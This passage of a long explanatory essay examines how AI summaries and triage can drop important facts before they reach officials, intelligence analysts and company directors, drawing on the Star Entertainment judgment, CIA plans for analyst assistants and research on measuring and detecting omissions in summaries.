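| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 0 |

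DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the AI provisions of an American defense bill at 38.75 for national security and zero for both antitrust and civil rights. GPT-5.2 scored the same provisions at 46 for safety and security, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each scored them at 43.75. An analyst using one of the last three models would therefore have learned that the bill also had a good deal to do with the safety of AI systems.

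In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, an article about the study, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) express the difference as the share of a model's total weight that goes to a single dimension. If a model gave a bill scores of 70, 10, 10, 5 and 5, the top share would be 70%. An even spread would put 20% on each dimension. They report that Grok put more than 70% of its weight on one dimension in nearly two-thirds of cases, and more than 80% in over a third. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognize that a policy had several goals.

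One example is a Biden administration rule on which countries could buy the most powerful American AI systems. When asked simply what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all called it a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An official who read only a memo based on Grok's answer might not learn that the rule had oversight provisions.

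A concentrated score isn't necessarily wrong, though. Most of the similarity scores from the researchers' own model fall between 40 and 65. Even if one dimension scored 65 and the other four scored 40, the top dimension would have only about 29% of the total (65/225), so its scores can hardly ever show that a policy is about one thing. The model gave the defense provisions 49.29 for antitrust and 60.21 for national security, and many lawyers would think DeepSeek's zero for antitrust was more accurate. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the method compresses the range of scores, and that it measures whether a topic is present but not what the law does about it. The differences among the commercial models are therefore better evidence than their differences from the researchers' model.

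The researchers also ran a larger test on 883 American governance documents from a Georgetown University database, but with fewer models (their own, GPT-5.2 and Kimi). The three models sorted the documents in broadly similar ways when each document was classified by its highest-scoring dimension, though they often disagreed about whether a cybersecurity document belonged under national security or safety. The test doesn't include Grok, and sorting by the highest-scoring dimension reveals little about how much weight a model gives to the others. The paper groups Kimi with the models that spread their scores broadly, while the article groups it with DeepSeek and Grok because it tended to give zeros to dimensions it treated as irrelevant.

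These results don't show how StateChat changed, because the study tested its old model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not GPT-4.1. The study did test another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, which spread its scores widely, as Claude did. On these results, a switch to Grok would have been more worrying than a switch to an OpenAI model. The study also had models score documents against a checklist rather than summarize them. The models were told to look for audits, but a desk officer who asks for five main points gives no such hint, so ordinary summaries could differ between models either more or less than the scores did.

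The study can't identify the cause of the differences either. Carvão and colleagues list training data, later adjustment of the model, hidden instructions and ordinary variation between runs, and think all of them most likely contribute. They advise agencies to record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and what checks they made. Someone who found a gap in an old memo could then at least give the same cables to the same model and see whether the gap came back.

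### The CIA's AI-generated report

CIA analysts study secret reporting, embassy cables and public sources, and write assessments for senior officials. On April 9, 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects the year before and would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*.

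Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the CIA's AI-generated intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. The remarks that Government Executive reported don't go that far, and an analyst could still have commissioned, corrected and approved a report that AI generated. It is also unclear what kind of report it was. In intelligence work, "report" can mean a write-up of what one source said or an assessment that weighs many sources, and a mistake in an assessment is more likely to mislead a president. The CIA has not published the report or, as far as is known, said who read it.

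Ellis expects to have the coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They would help with triage, flag trends for analysts to examine, edit for clarity and check drafts against the profession's standards. Ellis promised that people would stay involved and that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But he also said it would help draft key judgments, the short list of conclusions at the top of an assessment. Busy senior officials may read nothing else. An analyst who starts from the software's list will probably edit it and may not notice a missing conclusion.

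Triage is likely to become more important because the volume of reporting is growing. Ellis said the agency had doubled its reporting on foreign technology. Unless the number of analysts covering the subject has also doubled, each has more to read and more reason to have software rank it.

Ellis predicted that within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. He also said that the CIA would use several vendors so that no single company could constrain its work. Using several vendors could also help with triage, because different models may miss different things.

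### How a report reaches the President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief is a short collection of intelligence articles for the president and a few other senior officials. The director of national intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, is responsible for it, and CIA analysts have traditionally written much of it. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who presented the Brief to a vice president, calls it the "apex product" of American intelligence.

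An item in the President's Daily Brief might start with a CIA officer abroad who writes up what a source has said, describes the source and warns how far the information can be trusted. An analyst in Washington reads that report alongside intercepted messages, satellite images, embassy cables and the local press, and decides whether it changes anything. If it does, the analyst drafts an article, perhaps a page long. Supervisors edit the draft, analysts at other agencies comment or object, and the Brief's staff choose which articles go in that day. A briefer then takes the Brief to the president or another recipient and brings back any questions.

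Ellis's plans would put assistants at the start of this process, where analysts choose what to read, and in the middle, where they draft. His reported remarks don't mention the Brief and aren't evidence that AI writes any of it. If an assistant does affect what the president reads, it is through its use several steps earlier. Supervisors, editors and briefers would mostly see the analyst's article, not the reports that an assistant had ranked too low for the analyst to open.

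Analysts at other agencies are a better safeguard if they read the material themselves. Suppose the CIA's triage misses 10% of important reports and another agency's triage of the same material also misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both agencies will miss the same 1% of important reports (0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model with similar instructions, they may miss many of the same reports, and the share missed by both could approach 10%. A comment from the second agency would then add less protection than it seems to.

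After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that requires intelligence analysis to be objective, timely and drawn from all available sources. Under the detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain they are and why, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. Curlee adds that the latest version strengthens protections for disagreement, such as footnotes that record a minority view. These rules directly counter what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, because they require analysts to pass some of the doubt up the hierarchy along with the conclusion.

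An assistant could help enforce several of these rules. It can detect in seconds that a draft never mentions the reliability of its main source. The rule about using all available sources is harder to enforce, because software given only the draft can't identify which reports the analyst never opened.

Editing for clarity also risks changing an analyst's judgment. The 2015 version of the directive gives numerical meanings to words of probability, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. An assistant that changed "likely" to "very likely" because it sounded more decisive would raise the stated probability without making the sentence read any worse. Analysts know these definitions and would probably catch the change in their own drafts, but they could easily overlook it by their fortieth draft of the month.

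Some people who study intelligence analysis fear that an assistant will shape how an analyst frames a problem before drafting begins, and that people will trust its fluent prose more than the evidence warrants. They also expect models to favor mainstream interpretations, whereas the profession employs some analysts specifically to argue against them. Junior analysts may also learn less if they debate their drafts with software instead of a senior colleague. These are mostly predictions, not findings from measurements of analysts at work. Proposed remedies include marking which parts of an assessment came from AI, recording the prompts, using more than one model, and reviewing failures to find out whether the software contributed.

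### When the human reviewer removes the finding

The CIA's promise to keep people involved is meant to protect readers from the software's mistakes, but a person reviewing an assessment can also remove a correct finding because a superior won't like it.

Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, a general who was about to speak to the president sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. She printed the slides, whose message had changed from minimal progress to progress. This was purely an omission, since the remaining slides could all have been accurate. No software was at fault, and more human review would have helped only if the reviewer had outranked the general or cared less about the answer.

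Curlee's second case dates from January 2025, when the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, relayed the request. The analysts concluded that the gang had not entered at the government's direction, which undercut the administration's case in court. According to Curlee, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and Gabbard removed him when he refused. Curlee also writes that the CIA retracted 19 finished assessments, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, for failing to meet standards of objectivity.

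Curlee is a critic of the administration and was close to some of these events. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and she grants that the CIA's review of an older assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found real problems, including a rushed timetable. But her argument about incentives doesn't depend on who is right about each case. Analysts who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over a conclusion have a reason to soften their own conclusions, and they will mostly do so before any reviewer sees a draft.

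An AI assistant has no career to protect, so it might keep an unwelcome judgment that a nervous analyst would have cut from a draft. The analyst can still delete the judgment or ask for a version that stresses the positive signs. A manager could also build such an instruction into the software, where it would affect every draft in the office.

Curlee proposes that Congress require agencies to give a written reason whenever they recall or substantially revise an assessment, send that reason to the congressional intelligence committees, and preserve the dissents. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but there would be a record of it. An agency that adopts assistants could keep a similar record of each draft, storing the model's version, the analyst's changes and the reviewer's changes separately. If a warning were missing from the final text, an investigator could then tell whether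 the model had left it out or a person had removed it.

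## Board papers and the Star Entertainment judgment

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from the board pack, the set of papers that management sends them before each meeting. In March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court became the first Australian judge to discuss in a judgment how directors might use AI to read these packs. The case, *ASIC v Bekier*, concerned executives at Star Entertainment, a casino company, who failed to tell their board about serious risks. Software played no part in the omission, as with the graph deleted in Baghdad.

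### What Star's executives knew and what the board heard

Star dealt with junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often lend them money to play. The largest was Suncity, which had its own gaming room, Salon 95. Suncity's turnover at Star rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), published by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that brought the case. The accounting firm KPMG had reported weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering, and the press had published allegations about Suncity and a rival casino company.

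Between 2013 and 2019, Star's customers withdrew more than A$900 million with China UnionPay cards from National Australia Bank machines on its premises. China UnionPay prohibited the use of its cards for gambling, but Star falsely told the bank in an email that customers used them only for "non-gambling purposes", as Shepparton News reported.

Star's non-executive directors, who don't run the company from day to day, received board packs and presentations assuring them that its processes were sound, according to the law firm Macpherson Kelley. Gregory Hawkins, who oversaw the Sydney casino, knew how Suncity's representatives were behaving in Salon 95 but did not tell the board at its meetings in July 2018 and August 2019.

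The court penalized four executives under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, which requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. Hawkins and Harry Theodore admitted their breaches before the trial. Lee found against Matthias Bekier and Paula Martin after the trial. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports their penalties.

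| Executive | Role at Star | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier | Chief executive | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin | General counsel and company secretary | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins | Chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore | Chief financial officer | A$60,000 | 9 months |

(ASIC's press release gives the bans for Hawkins and Theodore the wrong way round. People swap names in summaries too.)

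Bekier and Martin were both gatekeepers. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, described Bekier as the "key point of contact" between the board and the executive team, and Martin as one of the main custodians of information about several of the risks. Bekier intends to appeal.

Lee dismissed the case against the seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal. But he explained that the result reflected how ASIC had framed its claims and was not an endorsement of how the board had worked. With one limited exception, he thought the directors had failed to pursue lines of inquiry as rigorously as the directors of a casino should.

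An assistant that summarized Star's board packs perfectly would still have repeated management's assurances. It could have helped directors find a warning that was in the papers, but not one that Bekier or Martin left out.

### The swollen board pack

Some of the argument at trial did concern warnings in the papers. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directors argued nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand.

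Lee was critical of this argument, but he described the problem vividly. *AI and board reporting*, an article by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes him saying that the pack was once "a modest bundle of papers designed to assist judgment" and now resembled "an electronic publishing project". Executive summaries sit on top of summaries of summaries, followed by detailed papers and technical appendices. Each document may be sensible, but together they become "oppressive".

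Directors respond by doing their own triage. They read what looks central, scan what looks material, and trust that management would have "signalled plainly" anything alarming. MinterEllison's *When risk gets lost in the noise* quotes that phrase.

That trust is less safe because not everyone who writes board papers wants the alarming parts noticed. Lee thought that packs also serve, unofficially, to protect the people who prepare them from criticism. A manager who puts a warning in an appendix on page 340 can later say that the board was told, so the manager has more reason to include everything than to point out which page matters.

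*Board Overload* (2026), a paper based on meeting data, surveys and interviews with directors, traces the volume of board papers partly to the growing list of matters that regulators want boards to handle, so management isn't solely to blame. The paper also reports that directors' responsibilities have expanded dramatically while board sizes and the number of meetings have barely changed. A director who spends two minutes on each page of a 600-page pack needs 20 hours to read it. Over eight meetings a year, that comes to 160 hours, or four full working weeks, and many directors sit on more than one board.

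### What directors already had to read

The best-known Australian case on this subject is *ASIC v Healey*, decided in 2011 and usually called Centro, after the shopping-center group involved. Centro's 2007 accounts classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and omitted US$1.75 billion in guarantees. The directors relied on management and an outside auditor when they approved the accounts. Justice John Middleton found that they had breached their duties, because they should have noticed the mistakes by reading the accounts carefully and comparing them with what they already knew about the group's debts.

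Middleton accepted that directors don't need "infinite knowledge or ability" and can leave the preparation of accounts to others. But each director must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the available information, understand it and apply an inquiring mind. The chief justice of New South Wales quotes this passage in a lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026). Middleton also said a board can control the information it receives. Directors who get too much can tell management to send something shorter and clearer, so they can't use the volume as an excuse.

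Directors still do not have to read every page with equal care. Lee restated the rule that they may rely on management's information without checking it unless they know, or ought to know, something that makes relying on it unreasonable. But they must examine the material themselves for an important matter that belongs specifically to the board, such as approving the accounts. Ashurst, another law firm, adds that directors of a riskier business must be more diligent.

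An assistant asked to summarize Centro's accounts would probably have reported the debt as long-term, because the accounts classified it that way. An assistant that also compared the accounts with earlier board papers about the group's loans might have caught the contradiction.

### Lee's remarks on AI

Lee did not object to directors using AI. He wrote that it would be "jejune to deny" that many already used it informally to prepare for meetings, and suggested that "principled and transparent" use could relieve some of the overload. But he regarded analyzing and understanding management's information as a core function of the board, whatever tools directors use to read it. Sharry and colleagues call the duty under section 180(1) "personal and non-delegable", which fits Lee's reasoning.

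Law firms disagree about how much this allows. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) concludes that directors still have "no clear pathway" for using AI to carry out their duties. Sharry and colleagues are more relaxed and suggest uses such as looking for anomalies in financial reports, checking whether an earlier board considered a similar acquisition, and preparing questions for management. Their view seems closer to Lee's remarks, since he warned against substituting a summary for careful reading, which none of these uses requires.

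Lee's remarks cover both direct and upstream use, which carry different risks. In direct use, a director might privately paste the pack into a chatbot. The company then can't find out what the director relied on, and the director may have exposed confidential material or lost legal privilege, which protects legal advice from disclosure to an opponent. Valeska Bloch, a partner at the law firm Allens, considers this unauthorized use the most common mistake directors make with AI, according to AICD's *Using AI on board papers*.

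When management writes parts of the pack with an AI assistant, directors may not know which parts. The assistant also makes long papers easier to produce. Bell asks whether management will send more material once it knows that directors have AI to read it. Lee said that directors must be able to digest their papers without AI, which suggests that a company can't justify a 900-page pack by pointing to its directors' AI tools.

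The effects of the two uses can also compound. If management uses an assistant to expand ten facts into a forty-page paper, and a director uses another to summarize that paper in ten lines, the summary may not contain the same ten facts.

Lee wanted boards to adopt formal policies on AI and not "just wink at informal 'shadow' use". Bell endorsed this and proposed that management tell the board when it has used AI in a paper, how it did so and what it checked.

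The judgment's remarks about AI did not decide the case. Star's contraventions predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and nobody's liability depended on how a director had used an AI assistant. The remarks are obiter dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website about unauthorized AI use, criticizes law firms for treating the AI passages as a secondary finding. The firms were right that the passages were secondary, although directors have little other judicial guidance on using AI.

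The Corporations Act may matter more than the remarks. Under section 189, a court presumes that a director reasonably relied on information if it came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, fellow director or committee, and the director relied on it in good faith after assessing it independently. An assistant is none of these, so a director who relies on a two-page note by the finance director may benefit from the presumption, while one who gets an identical note directly from an assistant apparently would not. If the finance director used an assistant to write the note, Bell thinks the director relying on it may also need good reason to believe that the finance director uses AI competently.

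### Three ways to read the same pack

In a hypothetical case, a casino's directors receive a 600-page pack before a meeting. On page 410, an internal audit report begins by calling the controls against money laundering "broadly effective". A table on page 433 shows that staff failed to check the source of funds for 14 of the 20 high-spending customers the auditors sampled. No court has ruled on a case like this, so the likely results have to be inferred from Centro, Star and the statute.

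The first director reads only an assistant's five-page summary, which repeats the words "broadly effective". This director has the weakest defense. A director who skimmed the full pack might also have missed the table, but one who opened none of the papers can hardly claim to have taken a diligent interest in them. Maddocks sees a significant risk of liability for anyone who relies solely on AI summaries.

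The second director reads the summary and then the four papers it flags, which come to 110 pages. The audit report is not among them because its conclusion is reassuring. This is close to the triage that Lee described, except that software now selects what looks central. Such triage may well be adequate for a paper on refurbishing the hotel. But money laundering is an obvious danger for a casino, and a reasonable director would probably open the audit report even if the assistant had not flagged it.

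The second director could do better by deciding in advance to read certain papers in full, such as the accounts, audit reports and letters from regulators, and using the assistant's ranking only for the rest. Otherwise, if all eight directors use the same assistant, they may all skip the audit report.

The third director reads the main papers and uses an assistant to look for what management has left out. The director gives it the previous year's packs and recent press coverage, then asks which promised reports have not appeared and which reassuring statements conflict with the figures. The assistant might find the table on page 433 or notice that the follow-up to an earlier audit is missing. This is the most promising of the three approaches because the director uses the software to question management.

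At Star, such a search might have shown a director the press allegations about Suncity alongside management's assurances and given them a reason to ask about Salon 95. It could not have revealed what Hawkins knew unless he had written it in a document the assistant could read.

The third approach also creates a legal problem. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the Star case lets boards rely on management only until obvious red flags require harder questions. If the assistant lists 30 possible gaps and the director follows up on five, the other 25 may remain in a chat log. Bell foresees an "avalanche of discovery", in which regulators and litigants demand directors' AI records and use them in cross-examination. A cautious director might decide it's safer not to ask the assistant about gaps.

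That would be a poor outcome, because the director who asks is the most diligent of the three. Courts could avoid encouraging it by considering whether the director chose sensibly among the 30 items with the information available at the time, instead of treating every unanswered item as an ignored warning.

### What board software offers and who sets it up

The main vendors of board software now offer assistants that could support all three ways of reading. In 2026, Diligent introduced an "AI Board Member" that it says can analyze current and past board papers, identify risks and gaps, and track actions. Nasdaq and Govenda reportedly sell similar tools. Board Intelligence's *Section 172 in the age of AI* describes an assistant that summarizes papers, recaps earlier packs, and points out options or affected groups that a paper omits.

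Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, announced in April 2026 that it was using a boardroom tool from Board Intelligence. Bell notes that executives reportedly used it mostly to prepare for meetings. It might eventually also help check decisions for bias. Pippa Begg, the vendor's chief executive, has imagined directors bringing laptops into the meeting and interrupting with an objection suggested by the assistant. Bell worries that this could stifle or steer discussion. It could also help a quiet director raise a point that nobody else wants to hear. The effect depends largely on whether the other directors then debate the point or simply defer to it.

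Board Intelligence advises directors to ask what the AI has left out. This is good advice but hard to follow, because directors can check a summary only by reading the whole report, as NACD, an American association of corporate directors, argued in late 2024. A board can at least test the assistant on a sample of papers.

A company secretary typically runs the portal through which directors receive their papers, and controls who can see what. Management writes the papers, possibly with help from the portal vendor's assistant. Directors choose what to ask the assistant but can search only the material the portal makes available. If the secretary limits the assistant to the current pack, a director can't use it to discover that a report promised last year never arrived.

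Star's company secretary, Martin, also gave the company its legal advice and later ran its risk management. The court found that she had failed to inform the board properly. There is no reason to think she would have tampered with an assistant, but a board that wants software to find what management has left out should not leave the setup entirely to someone in management. The non-executive directors could agree on a few standing questions themselves and choose which past papers the assistant can search.

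The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth reads Star as a case about information architecture, the systems that determine what reaches the board. On this view, directors need to understand the limits of an assistant's output before using it in a decision. For a board pack, that would include knowing which documents the assistant could search.

### Surveys of directors' use

Surveys suggest that AI is common among business leaders but much less established in boardrooms. Bell cites a March 2025 survey by the Institute of Directors in Britain in which 62.5% of business leaders used AI at work, about half of them only "sometimes". In a 2025 survey of 638 American directors by the accounting firm PwC, 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. The AICD reports Canadian research in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet a regular part of discussions about strategy.

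These figures can't be combined into an estimate of how many directors read board papers through an assistant. The British survey counts a business leader who uses AI to write advertisements. A director who privately uses AI to summarize every board pack might truthfully tell PwC that the board does not use it. In interviews, the AICD found individual directors experimenting informally while their boards held back. Some of those directors have reason not to report such use, especially if company policy forbids it.

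In April 2026, Bell's researchers checked the board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies and found that none mentioned generative AI.

### Reporting systems in English and Delaware law

English law is similar to Australia's. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. In a case that followed the 1995 collapse of Barings, a bank ruined by losses that its trader Nick Leeson had hidden, the court held that directors must stay informed enough to supervise the business. They can delegate tasks but must still supervise the people who do them.

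The law is more lenient toward careless directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the Caremark decision of 1996 and later cases, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must not knowingly ignore those reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a director read a paper carelessly.

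In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths. Managers had received worrying test results, but according to the complaint, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

A Delaware board that bought an assistant and never asked how it chose what to flag would probably not be liable for that alone, because even a poor reporting system counts as having one. The directors would be more likely to be liable if the assistant put a contamination report at the top of their board papers and they did nothing, because the assistant's records could help shareholders prove that they knew about the contamination.

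## How much summaries leave out, and how omissions can be detected

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often AI assistants miss something important in a chief executive's email or a minister's briefings. The best figures come from other fields, especially medicine, where reviewers can compare a summary with the full patient record. Most doctors who use these tools read the summaries themselves, so the figures are a better guide to direct use than to upstream use.

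### Missed messages

The nearest thing to a measured miss rate for email comes from one person's inbox. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, compared eleven ways of sorting 231 messages in Italian and English. A simple statistical program, trained on about 200 labeled messages, had the highest accuracy on each separate judgment, such as whether a message was urgent. But when Lucca combined those judgments into actions, the program ignored 18% of the 68 messages that needed a reply or a task (about 12), while the best general-purpose language model ignored 4% (about 3). Adjusting the program's cutoff to account for the harm of missing a message reduced the number it ignored to 7.

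This figure is the most relevant for an executive who reads messages through an assistant, but it is based on very few messages. It also excludes messages that a leader needs to know about but not act on.

Other kinds of triage have produced very different results. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), a small OpenAI model caught 98.4% of the inquiries that were urgent or worse. Its overall score was lower than those of the leading models, so a clinic choosing by overall score would have picked a system that missed more urgent patients. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of using a language model to sort computer security alerts. The best dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that came from attacks, and having the model review its own answers did not improve on that.

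Some people who write to a leader would rather their bad news went unnoticed, much as network attackers try to look like ordinary traffic. Others want the leader to understand their problems, as patients usually do at a clinic.

### Omissions in medical and legal summaries

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patient charts. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and false information 5 times, and the 46 mentions cover only the gaps they noticed. The tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, so it sometimes read just two of a patient's notes. But it also left out facts from notes it had read, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. The physicians liked the tool on the whole, and some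 gave a summary a positive rating on the vendor's form before describing its problems in the comment box. A survey that only asked executives or officials how satisfied they were could therefore miss omissions.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two emergency doctors checked each of 100 GPT-4 summaries against the original note, typically about 800 words long. They found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant and 42% contained something invented. Most of the errors were harmless, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, but two omissions could have led to permanent injury. Newer models may omit less than GPT-4, but most board papers are far longer than these notes, which may make omissions more likely.

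Some figures are much lower. One study found that AI-written medical notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The two results are compatible because they count different things. If a conversation has 20 important sentences, and each has an independent 3.45% chance of being left out, the chance that a summary omits at least one is 1 − 0.9655²⁰, or about 50%.

The reviewers' standard affects the count even more than the unit does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. To test how much their method affected the count, they had one model review the same 1,295 suspected errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one. It confirmed 9.3%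 under the strict instruction and 79% under the lenient one. Omission is the most common failure in most of this research, but that finding depends partly on what reviewers count as an omission.

Omission rates from medical summaries probably apply only loosely to briefings. Doctors know that a note should cover allergies, medication and examination results, so a reviewer can check for each one. A briefing on whether to close a plant has no such standard list, so an important fact is easier to leave out and its absence is harder to notice.

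Lawsuits are a closer match, because a summary of one has to combine many long documents. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 American civil rights cases, the longest about 512,000 tokens. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date and the remedies sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured 55.3% of the checklist content in the experts' summaries, even though its instructions defined every item. It did worse on longer cases. Models were especially likely to omit rare items such as settlements, which are often what a client or board most needs to know about. Newer models may well do better, but a short summary of a 600-page pack will probably still leave out more than a summary of a two-page letter.

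People also leave things out when they summarize. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, and one reason they gave was that the AI had not omitted important information. An organization that finds a 10% miss rate in its assistant should measure its staff's miss rate the same way before deciding to go back to them.

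### What survives three summaries

Information often passes through several summaries before it reaches a leader. A plant's software summarizes an incident report, a regional manager uses another assistant to condense that summary, and head office shortens the result for the chief executive. If each summary keeps 90% of the important facts it receives, 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the chief executive. At the 5.8% miss rate of the best model in Zhong and colleagues' meeting tests, 84% would.

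The independence assumption probably overstates the total loss. Some facts, such as a headline cost, are easier to keep than others, so a fact that survives the first summary is more likely to survive the second. In the extreme case, all three summaries would drop the same 10% and the chief executive would get 18 of the 20 facts. But the two missing facts would then tend to be of one kind, perhaps conditions and objections, and facts of that kind would be lost from every plant.

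An auditor who checks only the last step would compare head office's version with the regional manager's and find 10% missing. The auditor would need the incident report to find the other omissions.

### Why a model can overlook a gap

Early evidence was discouraging about whether a second AI system could compare a summary with its source and report what is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

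The researchers scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed lines and false alarms. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of deleted lines that it found. If ten lines were deleted and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, P is 75%, R is 60% and F1 is about 67%. The best model in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. When they inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested found nearly all of the inserted lines in the poems and scored at least 86% on the code.

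Fu and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in how these models work. Each token draws on the tokens around it, and a deleted line leaves none to draw on. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose for all three models:

| Model | Lines deleted without a trace | Each gap marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
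| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

In June 2026 the project website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had 2025 models at the top of its ranking, so the scores don't show how current models would do. The task is also artificial. An ordinary program can find every deletion in a poem by comparing the two versions line by line, but that doesn't work for a summary, which is supposed to leave out most of the original and rewords nearly everything it keeps.

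Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a newer, more realistic test in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took medical notes and made a flawed copy of each, either by removing one fact or by adding or altering one, then had a language model score both versions against the transcript of the consultation. When a fact had been added or altered, the model ranked the two versions correctly 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the instructions. When a fact had been removed, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. A model from a second company showed a similar gap.

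Those tests mostly did not let the model reason before answering, which keeps costs down but may understate what it can do. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors. People therefore aren't especially good at catching omissions either, but unlike the model, they don't seem to be worse at it than at catching other errors.

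### Learning from older summaries what matters

A program that looks for omissions needs a standard for which facts belong in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) based theirs on what clinicians had included in past summaries. They collected the records of 5,000 hospital stays at a large academic medical center, along with the account of each stay that a clinician had written for the discharge summary. A language model compared all 2.9 million sentences in the records with those accounts and marked each as stated, indirectly reflected, or absent. About 36% were stated or reflected.

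The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict, from the record alone, which sentences a clinician would have used. The model uses a sentence's wording, its position, how often the record repeats it and what surrounds it. When an assistant writes a new summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in that patient's record and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR flags those it doesn't. Screening a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

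Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each summary, they saw ten flagged by OmitEHR and ten flagged by a system that asked a language model which sentences were important.

| | OmitEHR | Language model judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Possible omissions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| At least one clinician agreed | 141 | 83 |
| Both clinicians agreed | 71 | 17 |
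| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

These are good results for such a cheap check, and they suggest that almost every summary lacked something that two doctors would have wanted. However, nobody checked the full records for omissions that OmitEHR failed to flag, so its miss rate is unknown. The reviewers also saw an AI-written explanation of each candidate omission's context, which may have influenced them. The two doctors agreed on only half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. Ministers and their officials would probably disagree at least as often about what belongs in a briefing.

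A government department or company could copy the method by training a model on its old briefings and the documents behind them. But what past gatekeepers chose to include would then become the standard for what is important. Suppose a manufacturer has ten years of weekly briefings for its chief executive, and the chiefs of staff who wrote them nearly always left out test results from junior engineers. A detector trained on those briefings would treat such results as unimportant, so it wouldn't flag a new assistant's omission of the failed valve test. At Star, training on papers that reassured the board about Suncity could have produced a detector that classified the reassurance as complete.

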